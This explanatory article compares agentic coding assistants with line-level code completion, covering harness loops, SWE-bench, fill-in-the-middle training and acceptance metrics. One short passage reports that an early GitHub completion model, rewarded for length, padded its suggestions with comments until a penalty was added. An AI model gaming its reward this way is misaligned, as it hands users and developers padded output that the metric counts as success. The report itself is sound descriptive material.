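# Agentic coding assistants: how planning, file editing and tool calling differ from line-level code completion

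## What is an agentic coding assistant?

An agentic coding assistant is software that uses a language model to carry out a programming task in several steps. The programmer describes the task in ordinary language. The assistant searches the project's files, changes them, runs commands, and uses the results to choose what to do next. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, the code editor Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent mode all work this way. They grew out of line completion, a simpler tool that calls a model once to suggest text at the programmer's cursor, which the programmer can accept or ignore.

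Both kinds of assistant use a language model, which predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account in one call. The model only predicts text. It cannot open a file or run a program, so outputting the sentence "run the tests" does not run them.

The harness (some papers say "scaffold") is the software around the model that acts on its output. It builds the prompt (the text sent to the model in each call), carries out the actions specified in the output, and decides when to stop. Nikolic (2025), in *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)*, described one harness as of February 2025. Its prompt contained the user's request, a summary of the project's structure in place of the full code, facts about the machine such as its operating system, and a description of each tool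 the model could call. The tools searched the project, read files, ran commands, collected error messages and applied changes. OpenAI's Codex CLI is built similarly. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, noted that its main prompt "runs in a loop", and that prompt includes the statement that the program "wraps OpenAI models". Developers can choose the model separately from the harness. Copilot's harness worked with both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet in early 2025, and its developers saw the two models behave differently under much the same prompt.

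A coding assistant is agentic if the results of its actions go back into the model and shape its next step. When GitHub, the code-hosting company that makes Copilot, introduced agent mode, it wrote that Copilot would iterate on "not just its own output, but the result of that output". A chat assistant that explains an error message is not agentic, because the programmer has to run the corrected code and paste the next error into the conversation. The definition doesn't depend on how much freedom the assistant has. The first version of Copilot's agent mode needed the user's approval for every terminal command, but it was still agentic because the output of each command went back to the model.

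### A small example

Suppose the file `db.py` in a Python project contains a function, `get_user(id)`, that looks up a user in a database. A programmer wants to rename it `fetch_user` and add a second argument, `timeout`, to limit how long the program waits for an answer. The line `user = get_user(id)` occurs twice in `api.py`, `jobs.py` contains another call, and `tests/test_db.py` contains the project's only test of the function.

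These files sit in a repository, which holds a project's files together with the history of changes to them. A programmer usually looks at a change as a diff, a list of the lines that it removes and adds. For the first line of the function the diff is short:

```diff
-def get_user(id):
+def fetch_user(id, timeout):
```

The test is part of the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code and check its results. Many projects also use a linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes in code without running it. Programmers often run both from a terminal, a window where they type commands.

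With line completion, the programmer opens each of the four files, goes to each place that needs a change and accepts a suggestion. With a multi-file editing tool, the programmer selects the four files, asks for the change once and reviews the edits, but still has to know which files matter and run the tests afterwards. An agent can start from the request alone. It searches the repository for `get_user`, reads the files that contain the name, edits them and runs the test suite. If it overlooks the test file, the test fails because `get_user` no longer exists, and the error message goes into the next model call, where the model can use it to correct the test.

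A forgotten call in `jobs.py` is harder to catch because the test covers only `db.py`. The suite passes while `jobs.py` is broken, so an agent that relied on the tests alone would stop too early.

### From completion to agents, 2021 to 2026

GitHub (2021) launched a technical preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021. Copilot suggested whole lines or entire functions based on the code the programmer was working on. It ran on OpenAI Codex, a model that predates the coding agent now called Codex.

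Chat came next. GitHub (2023) made Copilot Chat generally available on 29 December 2023 in Microsoft's editors Visual Studio Code (VS Code) and Visual Studio. Programmers could ask it in ordinary language to explain code, look for security holes or write tests.

In 2024 the tools began to change several files at once. Cursor added an experimental feature for this, Composer, in version 0.37. Cursor's *Changelog* doesn't date that version, but it probably came out between 7 July and 2 August 2024. A user in the forum thread *Multi-file edits* gave the first date as the preceding version's build date, and Cursor (2024) announced further improvements to Composer on the second. (Cursor later gave the same name to its own model, which Bloomberg's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025) covered.) On 29 October, GitHub (2024) previewed Copilot Edits, its own tool for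 multi-file editing. The user added files to a "working set", described the change and reviewed the edits in place.

The first agents in these editors took over choosing files and running commands from the user. Cursor's changelog entry *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages* (24 November 2024) introduced an early agent that could "pick its own context and use the terminal". Copilot's agent mode arrived on 6 February 2025, as a preview in the test version of VS Code. GitHub (2025) published the release notes that day, though it counted the feature as part of its January release. TestingCatalog's *New Agent Mode in GitHub Copilot lets developers delegate coding tasks* (2025) reproduces a post from the same day by Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive.

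Copilot Edits also left preview that day. Completion kept developing alongside agents, as GitHub began previewing next-edit suggestions, which predict the programmer's next change even when it is away from the cursor. Agent mode reached all VS Code users at the beginning of April and several other editors by 19 May (Savage, 2025, *Agent mode for every developer*). Cursor went further by merging Chat, Composer and Agent into one interface and making its agent the default (Cursor, *Agent is ready and UI refresh*).

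Agents also moved out of the editor. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (24 February 2025) introduced Claude Code as a "limited research preview". It ran in the terminal, where it could search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and send its changes to GitHub. OpenAI (2025) released Codex CLI, also a terminal agent, on 16 April and made its source code public. In its February announcement, GitHub had described an agent, codenamed Project Padawan, that would run on GitHub's own servers. A user would assign it an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. The agent would work in an isolated cloud machine and return a pull request, a proposed change that other people review before it joins the project.

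Plan modes, in which the agent studies the task and writes a plan before coding, spread during the rest of 2025. Claude Code had one by July. ClaudeLog's *Claude Code Release Notes* mention it under version 1.0.54, and Claude Fast, another independent site, dates the later version 1.0.60 to 24 July. Milich (2025) announced the beta of Cursor's Plan Mode in *Planning Mode Feature* on 30 September. GitHub (2025) added a plan mode to the test version of VS Code on 28 October, along with sub-agents, which have their own context windows and do part of the main agent's work.

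By late 2026 the boundaries between these products had blurred. VS Code now has an "Agents window", which was still in preview when GitHub (2026) described its July releases. In it a programmer can run Copilot, Claude or Codex sessions, give each one an isolated copy of the repository, and watch which tool each sub-agent is calling. On 9 November Anthropic (2026) added the model Claude Fable 5.2, with a context window of one million tokens, to Claude Code. *AI coding agents in 2026* (OpenChamber, 2026) covers 36 tools, including one made by OpenChamber, which declares the conflict of interest. Its classification of the market is still useful. Some products run an agent themselves, some put an interface around another company's agent, and some combine code generation with hosting for the finished application.

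### How SWE-bench tests an assistant

To compare assistants over hundreds of tasks, researchers need an automated check, and the best-known one is SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests with and without the developers' fix and kept only the cases in which the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

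For each task, the assistant receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix, and must produce a patch, a diff that a program can apply to the files. The benchmark software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, which the assistant never receives. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and check whether the patch solves the problem. The pass-to-pass tests passed on the old code and check whether the patch breaks something else. A task succeeds only if every test in both groups passes, and the success rate is the share of tasks that succeed.

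If the change to `get_user` were a SWE-bench task, the issue might be a request to limit how long a user lookup can take. The hidden test would call `fetch_user` with a timeout, which fails on the old code. If the issue didn't include the new name, an assistant could add a timeout to `get_user`, fulfill the request, and still fail the test.

Finding the code to change is a large part of the work. The average repository in SWE-bench has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests, while the developers' fix changes an average of 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. At roughly ten tokens per line, that repository contains more than four million tokens, several times the one-million-token context window of 2026. The first experiments on SWE-bench used no agents. A keyword search selected some files, and a single model call wrote the patch. When Jimenez and colleagues limited the search results to 27,000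 tokens, none of the files the developers had edited appeared in the results for almost half of the tasks.

Many of the original tasks were unfair in the way the `fetch_user` test would be. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The issue reported that the library ignored an option named `copy`, but the hidden test required a deprecation warning with exact wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the assistant could not read.

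OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people judging each. They scored two possible flaws from 0 to 3, an underspecified issue and tests that would reject valid solutions, and a single score of 2 or more excluded the task. This removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI made the process strict on purpose and acknowledged that it probably removed some sound tasks. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. The developers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of these and more than an hour for only 45.

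A success rate on either version depends on both the model and the harness. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4 had done many times better in one harness than in another on a subset of SWE-bench. The tasks and their solutions are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. Jimenez and colleagues checked for this by comparing results on issues from before and after the start of 2023, and found little difference for most models. But their models solved so few tasks of any date that the comparison was a weak test, and OpenAI thought contamination was likely. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

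Later benchmarks keep the basic design but use different tasks. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions for Java and other languages, versions with images in the issues, and FEA-Bench, which tests whether an assistant can add a new feature to a repository. SWE-bench Pro contains harder tasks that take longer to explore.

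## How does line-level code completion work?

A line completion comes from a single model call, which must finish within a fraction of a second and can use only the code in the editor.

### One suggestion in the first Copilot

Suppose the programmer in the `get_user` example is rewriting the first line of the function in `db.py`. The function body already passes `timeout` to the database. The programmer types `def fetch_user(id, ` and pauses. The closing `):` is already to the right of the cursor.

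In 2022, a pause in typing could trigger a request in Copilot. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub describe rules for choosing when to send a request, one of which ruled out positions in the middle of a word.

Copilot's editor extension built a prompt. In an interview with SE Radio (2022), the GitHub researcher Eddie Aftandilian described the simplest possible prompt as the text of the file from its beginning to the cursor. Copilot also added snippets from other files open in the editor, because a programmer who keeps switching between two files probably needs both for the same task. For example, if `api.py` is open in another tab, its calls to `get_user` may go into the prompt.

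*How GitHub Copilot is getting better at understanding your code* (GitHub, 2023) reports that models fast enough for Copilot could process about 6,000 characters at a time, or roughly 150 lines of code. The extension therefore ranked the snippets and left out those that didn't fit. When the engineers tested how closely a snippet had to match the code around the cursor, a very low threshold worked best, since even a poor match was better than none. Programmers accepted 5% more suggestions, in relative terms, when Copilot used code from their open tabs.

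The extension sent the prompt to OpenAI's Codex model, which ran on Microsoft's servers because it was too large for a programmer's own computer. Codex continued the text one token at a time, and Copilot displayed part of the result as "ghost text", pale letters at the cursor. In the example, the ghost text might be `timeout`, which the programmer can insert by pressing Tab or dismiss by typing anything else.

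Aftandilian said that Copilot didn't include the project's Git history or directory structure in the prompt, and mostly ignored configuration files even if they were open. It also treated the imports at the top of a file as complete, because they were complete in the published code that Codex had trained on. So it tended to use the libraries a file already imported, even where a programmer would have wanted it to recommend another.

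### Filling in the middle

A model that only continues text from left to right cannot use the code after the cursor. In the example, it would have to guess the name `timeout`, even though the name appears on the next line. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues solved this in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022) by rearranging the training data. They cut a document at two random places into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, and moved the middle to the end. A marker before each piece identifies it, and another marker follows the middle.

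Take these two lines of `db.py`, with `timeout` in the first line as the middle:

```python
def fetch_user(id, timeout):
    return run_query(id, timeout)
```

After the rearrangement the model trains on the following string, where the words in capitals stand for the markers:

```text
PREFIX  def fetch_user(id, 
SUFFIX  ):
            return run_query(id, timeout)
MIDDLE  timeout
END
```

The model still processes the string from left to right, but it reaches the suffix before the middle. In the editor, the extension sends everything up to and including the middle marker. The model then writes the missing text and finishes with the end marker, which signals that the new text joins the suffix.

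Bavarian and colleagues trained eight pairs of models, with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In each pair, one model was trained with half of its documents rearranged and the other with none. The model that learned the new skill from rearranged documents did as well as the other at ordinary left-to-right writing. Rearranging up to 90% of the documents also did no harm, but rearranging all of them did. Adding the skill to a finished model was much harder. Of 16 attempts at further training, only the one with the most data and the most aggressive settings matched a model that had learned the skill from the start.

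Where the training code is cut also matters. When the researchers cut it only between whole lines, a medium-sized model passed 1.5% of tests in which the gap could begin anywhere. Cutting at arbitrary characters raised that to 32.1%. Programmers often pause partway through a name, and this still causes errors. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, from October 2025, shows a model that completed `dat` as `dataet` instead of `dataset`.

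Models also have difficulty stopping at the right point. A left-to-right completion can end almost anywhere, but a middle has to connect to the suffix, and models sometimes reached their length limit before making that connection. Even so, in GitHub's tests on live users, programmers accepted 10% more of Copilot's suggestions once the prompt included the code after the cursor.

### Why speed governs the design

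A suggestion is useless if it arrives after the programmer has typed something else. In 2022, Aftandilian put the time for a completion at under half a second. By November 2024, Copilot was serving hundreds of millions of requests a day with an average response time under 200 milliseconds, according to QCon San Francisco's *Speaker* page for David Cheney, who led the work on the service that handles them. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, in its summary of Cheney's talk, puts the peak at about 8,000 requests per second, when the European afternoon overlaps with the American working day.

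The need for fast completions limits the size of the model. Larger models write better code but take longer. When GitHub looked for a model to predict edits, it found that small models were fast but performed poorly and large ones were accurate but too slow, so it trained its own.

Prompts also have to be short, because every extra token takes time to process. Sweep's *Open sourcing a 1.5B parameter Next-Edit Autocomplete Model* argues that unnecessary text disproportionately harms small models as well. It gives the example of a competing model whose prompt began with the model's name and developer, which doesn't help it complete code.

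Many requests become obsolete before the model answers, so Copilot cancels a request if the programmer has moved on. ZenML lists request cancellation among the service's main innovations, along with placing models in several regions of the world.

The server can save more time by caching its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them in the next call, as long as that beginning stays the same. If the prefix comes first, each new letter the programmer types changes the text before the suffix, and the server has to process the suffix again. Bavarian and colleagues therefore also trained their models on a version with the suffix first, so that new letters land at the end of the prompt and the server can reuse its results for everything before them. A model trained on both orders was also slightly more accurate with the suffix first, filling 59.5% of single-line gaps correctly,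 compared with 55.0% with the prefix first.

Even a fast service produces many suggestions that nobody uses. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that JetBrains code editors show only a third of the cloud completions that still fit the code when they are ready, and users accept about 30% of the ones shown. Users therefore accept roughly one in ten, so a perfect filter could in theory skip close to 90% without losing any that users accept.

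### How the Codex paper tested completion

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of research versions of Codex; a separate production version powered Copilot. The researchers wrote 164 short Python problems by hand because the public code used for training already contained solutions to many existing problems. In this benchmark, HumanEval, the model receives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the body, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem check it. The researchers used tests instead of comparing the text with a reference solution because wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

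They reported a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, they generated *n* = 200 attempts per problem and counted the correct ones, *c*. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, then for one problem

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts drawn at random from the 200 are all wrong. If 50 of the 200 are correct, the formula gives 25% for one attempt and about 95% for ten. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

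Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt, while GPT-3, the general language model it descended from, solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2% of them at least once. Code completion can't take advantage of the extra attempts, because the editor has no tests for a half-written function and a programmer doesn't want to read 100 suggestions. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried selecting the attempt whose tokens the model rated most probable on average. On a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, this raised the score from 37.7% for a single attempt to 44.5%. Using the tests to select an attempt gave 77.5%, so the model often wrote a correct function that the probability ranking did not select. Agents can run the tests themselves, as the next section explains.

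HumanEval is also easier in some ways than completing code in an editor. Each function stands alone and comes with a precise description, whereas `fetch_user` depends on a database and has callers in other files. The model also doesn't have to fit its code into an existing file. Bavarian and colleagues created tests of this by removing pieces from HumanEval's solutions and asking models to restore them. In 2025 GitHub used these tests to compare its completion model with a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, and GitHub's model did better on all four. GitHub found that chat models tended to insert code at the wrong place, repeat what came before the cursor or overwrite what came after.

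### What acceptance rate measures

Acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that the programmer accepts. It was 27% for Copilot in early 2022, when Ziegler and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 users and matched 2,047 responses to usage data. Acceptance rate correlated more strongly with how productive users felt than any other measure they tried, including whether the accepted code was still unchanged 30 seconds to ten minutes later. But the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for about 6% of the differences in how productive users felt. A later section covers trials that timed programmers at work.

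The acceptance rate depends heavily on which suggestions a tool shows. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a VS Code plugin with a filter that decides when to call the model, using signals such as typing speed and file navigation but never the code itself. The filter blocked 35% of model calls, and acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, although the filter didn't improve the suggestions themselves. It probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because if each call led to one suggestion, blocking only unwanted suggestions would have raised the rate to just 28.3%.

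Acceptance rate also counts every suggestion equally. Accepting the word `timeout` raises it as much as accepting an entire function, and short, obvious suggestions are easier to get right. GitHub optimised the original Copilot to maximise acceptance rate, but later concluded that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code. Its October 2025 model raised that number by 20% and acceptance by 12%, with 35% lower latency. However, rewarding length led an early version of that model to pad its suggestions with comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty.

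A rejected suggestion can still be useful. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives the example of a suggestion that contains the function name a programmer was trying to remember but has the wrong arguments. The programmer rejects the suggestion but uses the name.

Programmers may accept a suggestion without checking it. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students in a university Java course a completion tool that occasionally made a deliberately wrong suggestion, such as `count--` where the program needed `count++`. The students didn't know about this. Those who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also accepted more of the wrong ones (a correlation of 0.73). Part of that correlation is automatic, since anyone who accepts everything accepts the errors too. Accepting wrong suggestions was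 only weakly linked to worse results on the task (a correlation of −0.17), possibly because students could still repair the code afterwards.

### Next-edit suggestions

In the running example, completion can finish the new first line of `fetch_user` but helps little with the rest. The two lines `user = get_user(id)` in `api.py` are already complete, so it has nothing to fill in. The programmer has to find them, delete the old call and start typing. Completion may then supply the new name and argument. If the programmer forgets `jobs.py`, no suggestion appears there. Completion also never runs `tests/test_db.py`.

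Next-edit suggestions remove some of this work. According to GitHub Next's *Copilot Next Edit Suggestions*, a completion prompt contains a snapshot of the code, while a next-edit prompt also contains the programmer's recent edits, which are evidence of what they are trying to do. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) presents the task as a middle way between completion and chat, which makes the programmer stop and describe the change in words.

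*Copilot Next Edit Suggestions (preview)* (Murtaugh and Holland, 2025) described how Copilot's version worked in the editor. An arrow in the margin points to the suggested edit. Pressing Tab moves the cursor there, and pressing it again accepts the change. After the programmer adds `timeout` to the function, Copilot can suggest an extra argument wherever `db.py` itself calls the function. Copilot can also use an edit in one file to suggest a related edit in another. In one of Murtaugh and Holland's examples, a programmer adds a command to one file, opens a second file that lists commands, and gets a suggestion to register the new one. A programmer who opens `api.py` might similarly get suggestions for both calls, but still has to know that `api.py` needs changing.

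In *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training*, GitHub says that it first trained its next edit suggestions model on pull requests, since they contain diffs. The resulting model was reluctant to touch unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and did worse than a model without the special training. Pull requests record only the finished change, not the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts or the moments when the right choice was to leave the code alone. GitHub then recorded volunteers' editing sessions, and a small set of good recordings worked better than a larger, less selective one.

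Until early 2026, Copilot's next-edit suggestions covered only a small area around the cursor. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes how they were extended to the whole file by adding a second model that predicts only the location of the edit, which the existing model then writes. *NES* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that split the task the same way at the Chinese company Ant Group, where it served over 20,000 developers and returned suggestions in under 250 milliseconds. Developers accepted 51.55% of its suggested locations and 43.44% of its edits.

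The first version of Copilot's location model jumped too often because its training data contained few cases where the cursor should stay put, and adding more such cases helped. In a test on live users, programmers wrote 23% more code through next-edit suggestions than with the short-range version, though they rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. A further round of training reduced rejections by rewarding the model for predicting where the cursor actually went and penalising needless jumps. GitHub (2026) included the feature in its March notes on VS Code. Duvvur and colleagues described suggestions in other files as a future plan, and the current documentation still says that suggestions appear at the cursor or elsewhere in the same file.

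### Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor's completion feature, Tab, also predicts edits away from the cursor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company trains Tab on its users' reactions. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries different outputs, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely.

Older tools used a separate filter to hold back bad suggestions. In 2022, Copilot's filter computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked anything that scored below 15%. Cursor instead wanted its model to learn when to suggest nothing.

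Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the probability of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if *p*, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward shows suggestions only above that threshold. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

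The method works only with user reactions to the current version of the model, because data from an older version reflects choices the new one might not make. Cursor therefore released new versions to users throughout the day. Releasing one and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so there was plenty of data.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. Like acceptance rate, however, the reward counts a wrong suggestion as a success when a user presses Tab without reading it, as some of the students did.

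GitHub's three updates to its next-edit model in 2025 moved in the same direction. The table shows the changes GitHub measured against the model then in use. The last column is the product of the first two and estimates the change in accepted suggestions.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by the user | Accepted suggestions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% |
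| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

Only the April release clearly increased the number of edits that programmers accepted. The other two mainly reduced interruptions, which developers had complained about.

### Completion in 2026

Completion is still widely used, but its importance varies by product. In October 2025 GitHub called it the most widely used Copilot feature. At Cursor, agents have overtaken it. Truell, in *The third era of AI software development*, reports that the company had about 2.5 times as many users of Tab, its completion feature, as agent users in March 2025, and twice as many agent users as Tab users by February 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe applying the training method used for Tab to Composer, the model behind Cursor's own agent.

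Copilot's code completion still has the form it had in 2022. Visual Studio Code's November 2026 documentation, *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, recommends it to programmers who "want to keep writing code yourself". Copilot still takes its context from the current and open files, so the documentation advises keeping related files open. It also advises running the relevant tests before relying on a suggestion accepted in project code.

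## How does the agent loop work, and how does it differ from completion?

Line completion ends once the model answers. In an agent, the harness carries out the action in the answer, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

### The loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for OpenAI's Codex CLI. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```text
prompt = tool descriptions + instructions + environment + request

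for step in 1 ... max_steps:
    reply = call_model(prompt)
    prompt = prompt + reply
    if reply has no tool calls:
        show reply to the user
        stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = run(tool call)
        prompt = prompt + result

stop with the task unfinished
```

The first line builds the starting prompt. Like the Copilot prompt that Nikolic described, Codex's includes the request and the tool descriptions. It also states the current folder, the rules on which commands the agent may run, and any standing instructions from the user. Neither starting prompt contains any of the project's code unless the user attaches a file. A completion prompt, by contrast, consists mostly of code and contains no request.

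In the `get_user` example, the input to the first model call may include the name `db.py` but not the file's contents, so a sensible first reply is a tool call that searches for the function. A reply without a tool call ends the loop. It is usually a summary of the work, but it can also be a question for the user.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so Codex sends the whole history each time. If the starting prompt has *P* tokens and each step adds *D* more, then *n* calls send

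*nP* + *D* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. With *P* = 10,000 and *D* = 1,000, eight calls send 108,000 tokens and fifty send 1,725,000. Codex limits the cost by adding new material only at the end of the prompt, so that the server can reuse its cached results, as with suffix-first completion prompts. When the history gets too long for the context window, Codex shortens it through compaction, which a later section covers.

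### Where the loop comes from

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced the pattern that most coding agents now follow. They wrote the model's context at step *t* as

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

where each *a* is an action and each *o* is an observation, meaning whatever came back from the environment. The variable `prompt` in the pseudocode is this context. ReAct also lets the model write "thoughts", which change nothing outside the model and produce no observation, but stay in the context for later steps. After editing `db.py`, for example, a model might write that the callers still need changing.

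The original experiments did not involve code. Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM model a few worked examples and three actions for looking things up in Wikipedia. On a fact-checking test, ReAct was right 60.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% for reasoning without lookups and 58.9% for lookups without reasoning. On questions that required combining several articles, it did slightly worse than reasoning alone, 27.4% against 29.4%. When the researchers examined failures on those questions by hand, invented facts accounted for 56% of them with reasoning alone and none with ReAct. ReAct's most common problem was faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions.

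*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes part of this. It finds that ReAct's gains in sequential tasks, such as a text-based household game, came from how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not from mixing thoughts with actions. This weakens the case for the thoughts but doesn't address the other part of the method, returning the results of actions to the model, which is what makes an assistant agentic.

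### The running example, call by call

Suppose the programmer asks an agent to rename `get_user` to `fetch_user`, add a `timeout` argument and have every caller pass five seconds. A run might go like this:

| Model call | What the model requests | What the harness adds to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for `get_user` in `*.py` | Matches in `db.py`, `api.py` and `jobs.py` |
| 2 | Read those three files | Their contents |
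| 3 | Edit the function, its imports and its three calls | Confirmation of the edits |
| 4 | Run the test suite | `ImportError: cannot import name 'get_user' from 'db'`, from `tests/test_db.py` |
| 5 | Search for `get_user` in every folder | Two matches, both in `tests/test_db.py` |
| 6 | Edit the import and the call in that file | Confirmation of the edits |
| 7 | Run the test suite | All tests pass |
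| 8 | Nothing; it writes a summary for the user | The loop ends |

The first search missed the test file because the pattern `*.py` covers only the top folder, and the failing test revealed the mistake. The wider search in call 5 was as important as that failure, because it would also have found a forgotten call in `jobs.py`, which no test covers.

Copilot's agent mode uses the same kinds of evidence to correct its mistakes. GitHub's *Agent mode 101* lists syntax errors, terminal output, test results and build errors.

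A reply can also contain several tool calls, as in calls 2 and 3. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that runs up to five read-only calls at once but makes edits one at a time so that they don't interfere with each other.

Eight calls would be a short run for many models. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) ran five models on SWE-bench tasks, mainly in the open-source harness OpenHands. They counted each model call, plus the actions it leads to, as one step. On SWE-bench Verified, the median successful run took 48 steps for Qwen3-Coder and 95 for Laguna-XS.2, both small open models.

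### Completion and agent compared

| | Line completion | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The editor, when the programmer pauses | The programmer, by describing a task |
| What the model receives | Code around the cursor and snippets from open files | The request, a project summary and tool descriptions, then whatever the agent looks up |
| Model calls | One | One per step, often dozens |
| What it returns | Text at the cursor | Changed files and a closing message |
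| Feedback during the task | None | File contents, errors and test results after each action |
| Time | Under 200 milliseconds on average for Copilot in 2024 | Often minutes, including the commands it runs |
| Who checks the result | The programmer, one suggestion at a time | The agent, with tests and searches, then the programmer, who reviews the whole change |

These differences follow from the number of calls. A completion service has no time to run anything, whereas an agent can correct a bad first attempt if the tests expose it. But the agent does much more before anyone looks at its work, and its mistakes can spread across several files. Nikolic warned in 2025 that agent mode was slower than Copilot's multi-file edit mode and used up a free quota quickly, and recommended edit mode for well-defined tasks.

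### How 13 harnesses build the loop

The pseudocode leaves out most of what real harnesses do. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding harnesses, chosen from 22 candidates and including Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. It excludes products whose code is not public, such as Claude Code and Cursor. Rombaut fixed one version of each harness, traced its main loop through the code and described its design along 12 dimensions, citing a file and line number for each claim. Rombaut used language models to help navigate the code, and later rechecked 296 claims, confirming 267 and correcting 19, mostly for wrong line numbers. Nobody else repeated the analysis.

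Rombaut found five building blocks:

- ReAct is the basic loop of action and observation. Seven of the 13 harnesses use it as their main structure.
- In generate-test-repair, the harness itself runs a linter or tests after an edit and sends any failure back to the model.
- In plan-execute, the model writes a plan before it acts.
- In multi-attempt retry, the harness runs the whole task several times and picks one result. SWE-agent, a research harness from Princeton, can use a reviewer model to choose.
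- In tree search, the harness tries several next steps from the same point and can return to an earlier one. Moatless Tools scores each branch from −100 to +100 and uses the scores to decide where to continue.

Eleven of the 13 harnesses combine several of these. Mini-swe-agent, whose only tool is the command line, is the closest to a pure loop. Rombaut didn't measure performance, so the study can't show whether the combinations solve more tasks. It does show that knowing a harness uses ReAct tells you little about how it behaves.

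The harnesses also differ in who chooses the next action. The model chooses it in nine of them. In Aider, the user picks the files and the model has no tools. Prometheus lets the model choose tools within each stage but controls the order of the stages.

The remaining two, AutoCodeRover and Agentless, also fix the order of steps in advance, and Agentless has no agent loop. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) built Agentless to test whether software repair needed agents. They thought that the models of the time used complicated tools badly and went off course when left to make 30 or 40 choices freely, and that one misleading result could distort every later decision.

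Given the `get_user` task, Agentless would first show the model the request and the project's file names and ask which files probably need changing. It would then show only the class and function headers from those files, then the full code of the parts the model picked, so that the model could choose the exact locations to edit. Next, the model would write many alternative patches, around 40 per task in the original version. Agentless would run existing and newly written tests on them and select one using the results and a majority vote, without ever giving the model the test results.

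This design solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, at a cost of $0.70 per task. In mid-2024 that was the best result of any open-source system, including agents. The result depended on 2024 models being weak at directing themselves, and most of Rombaut's harnesses have since moved to letting the model direct its own work. The design is still useful in training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a simplified form of it so that reinforcement learning could focus on one skill, writing the patch.

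### Hard cases

Agentless makes many model calls and runs tests, but it isn't an agent because it doesn't feed the results of its actions back to the model. The same criterion helps classify tools closer to completion.

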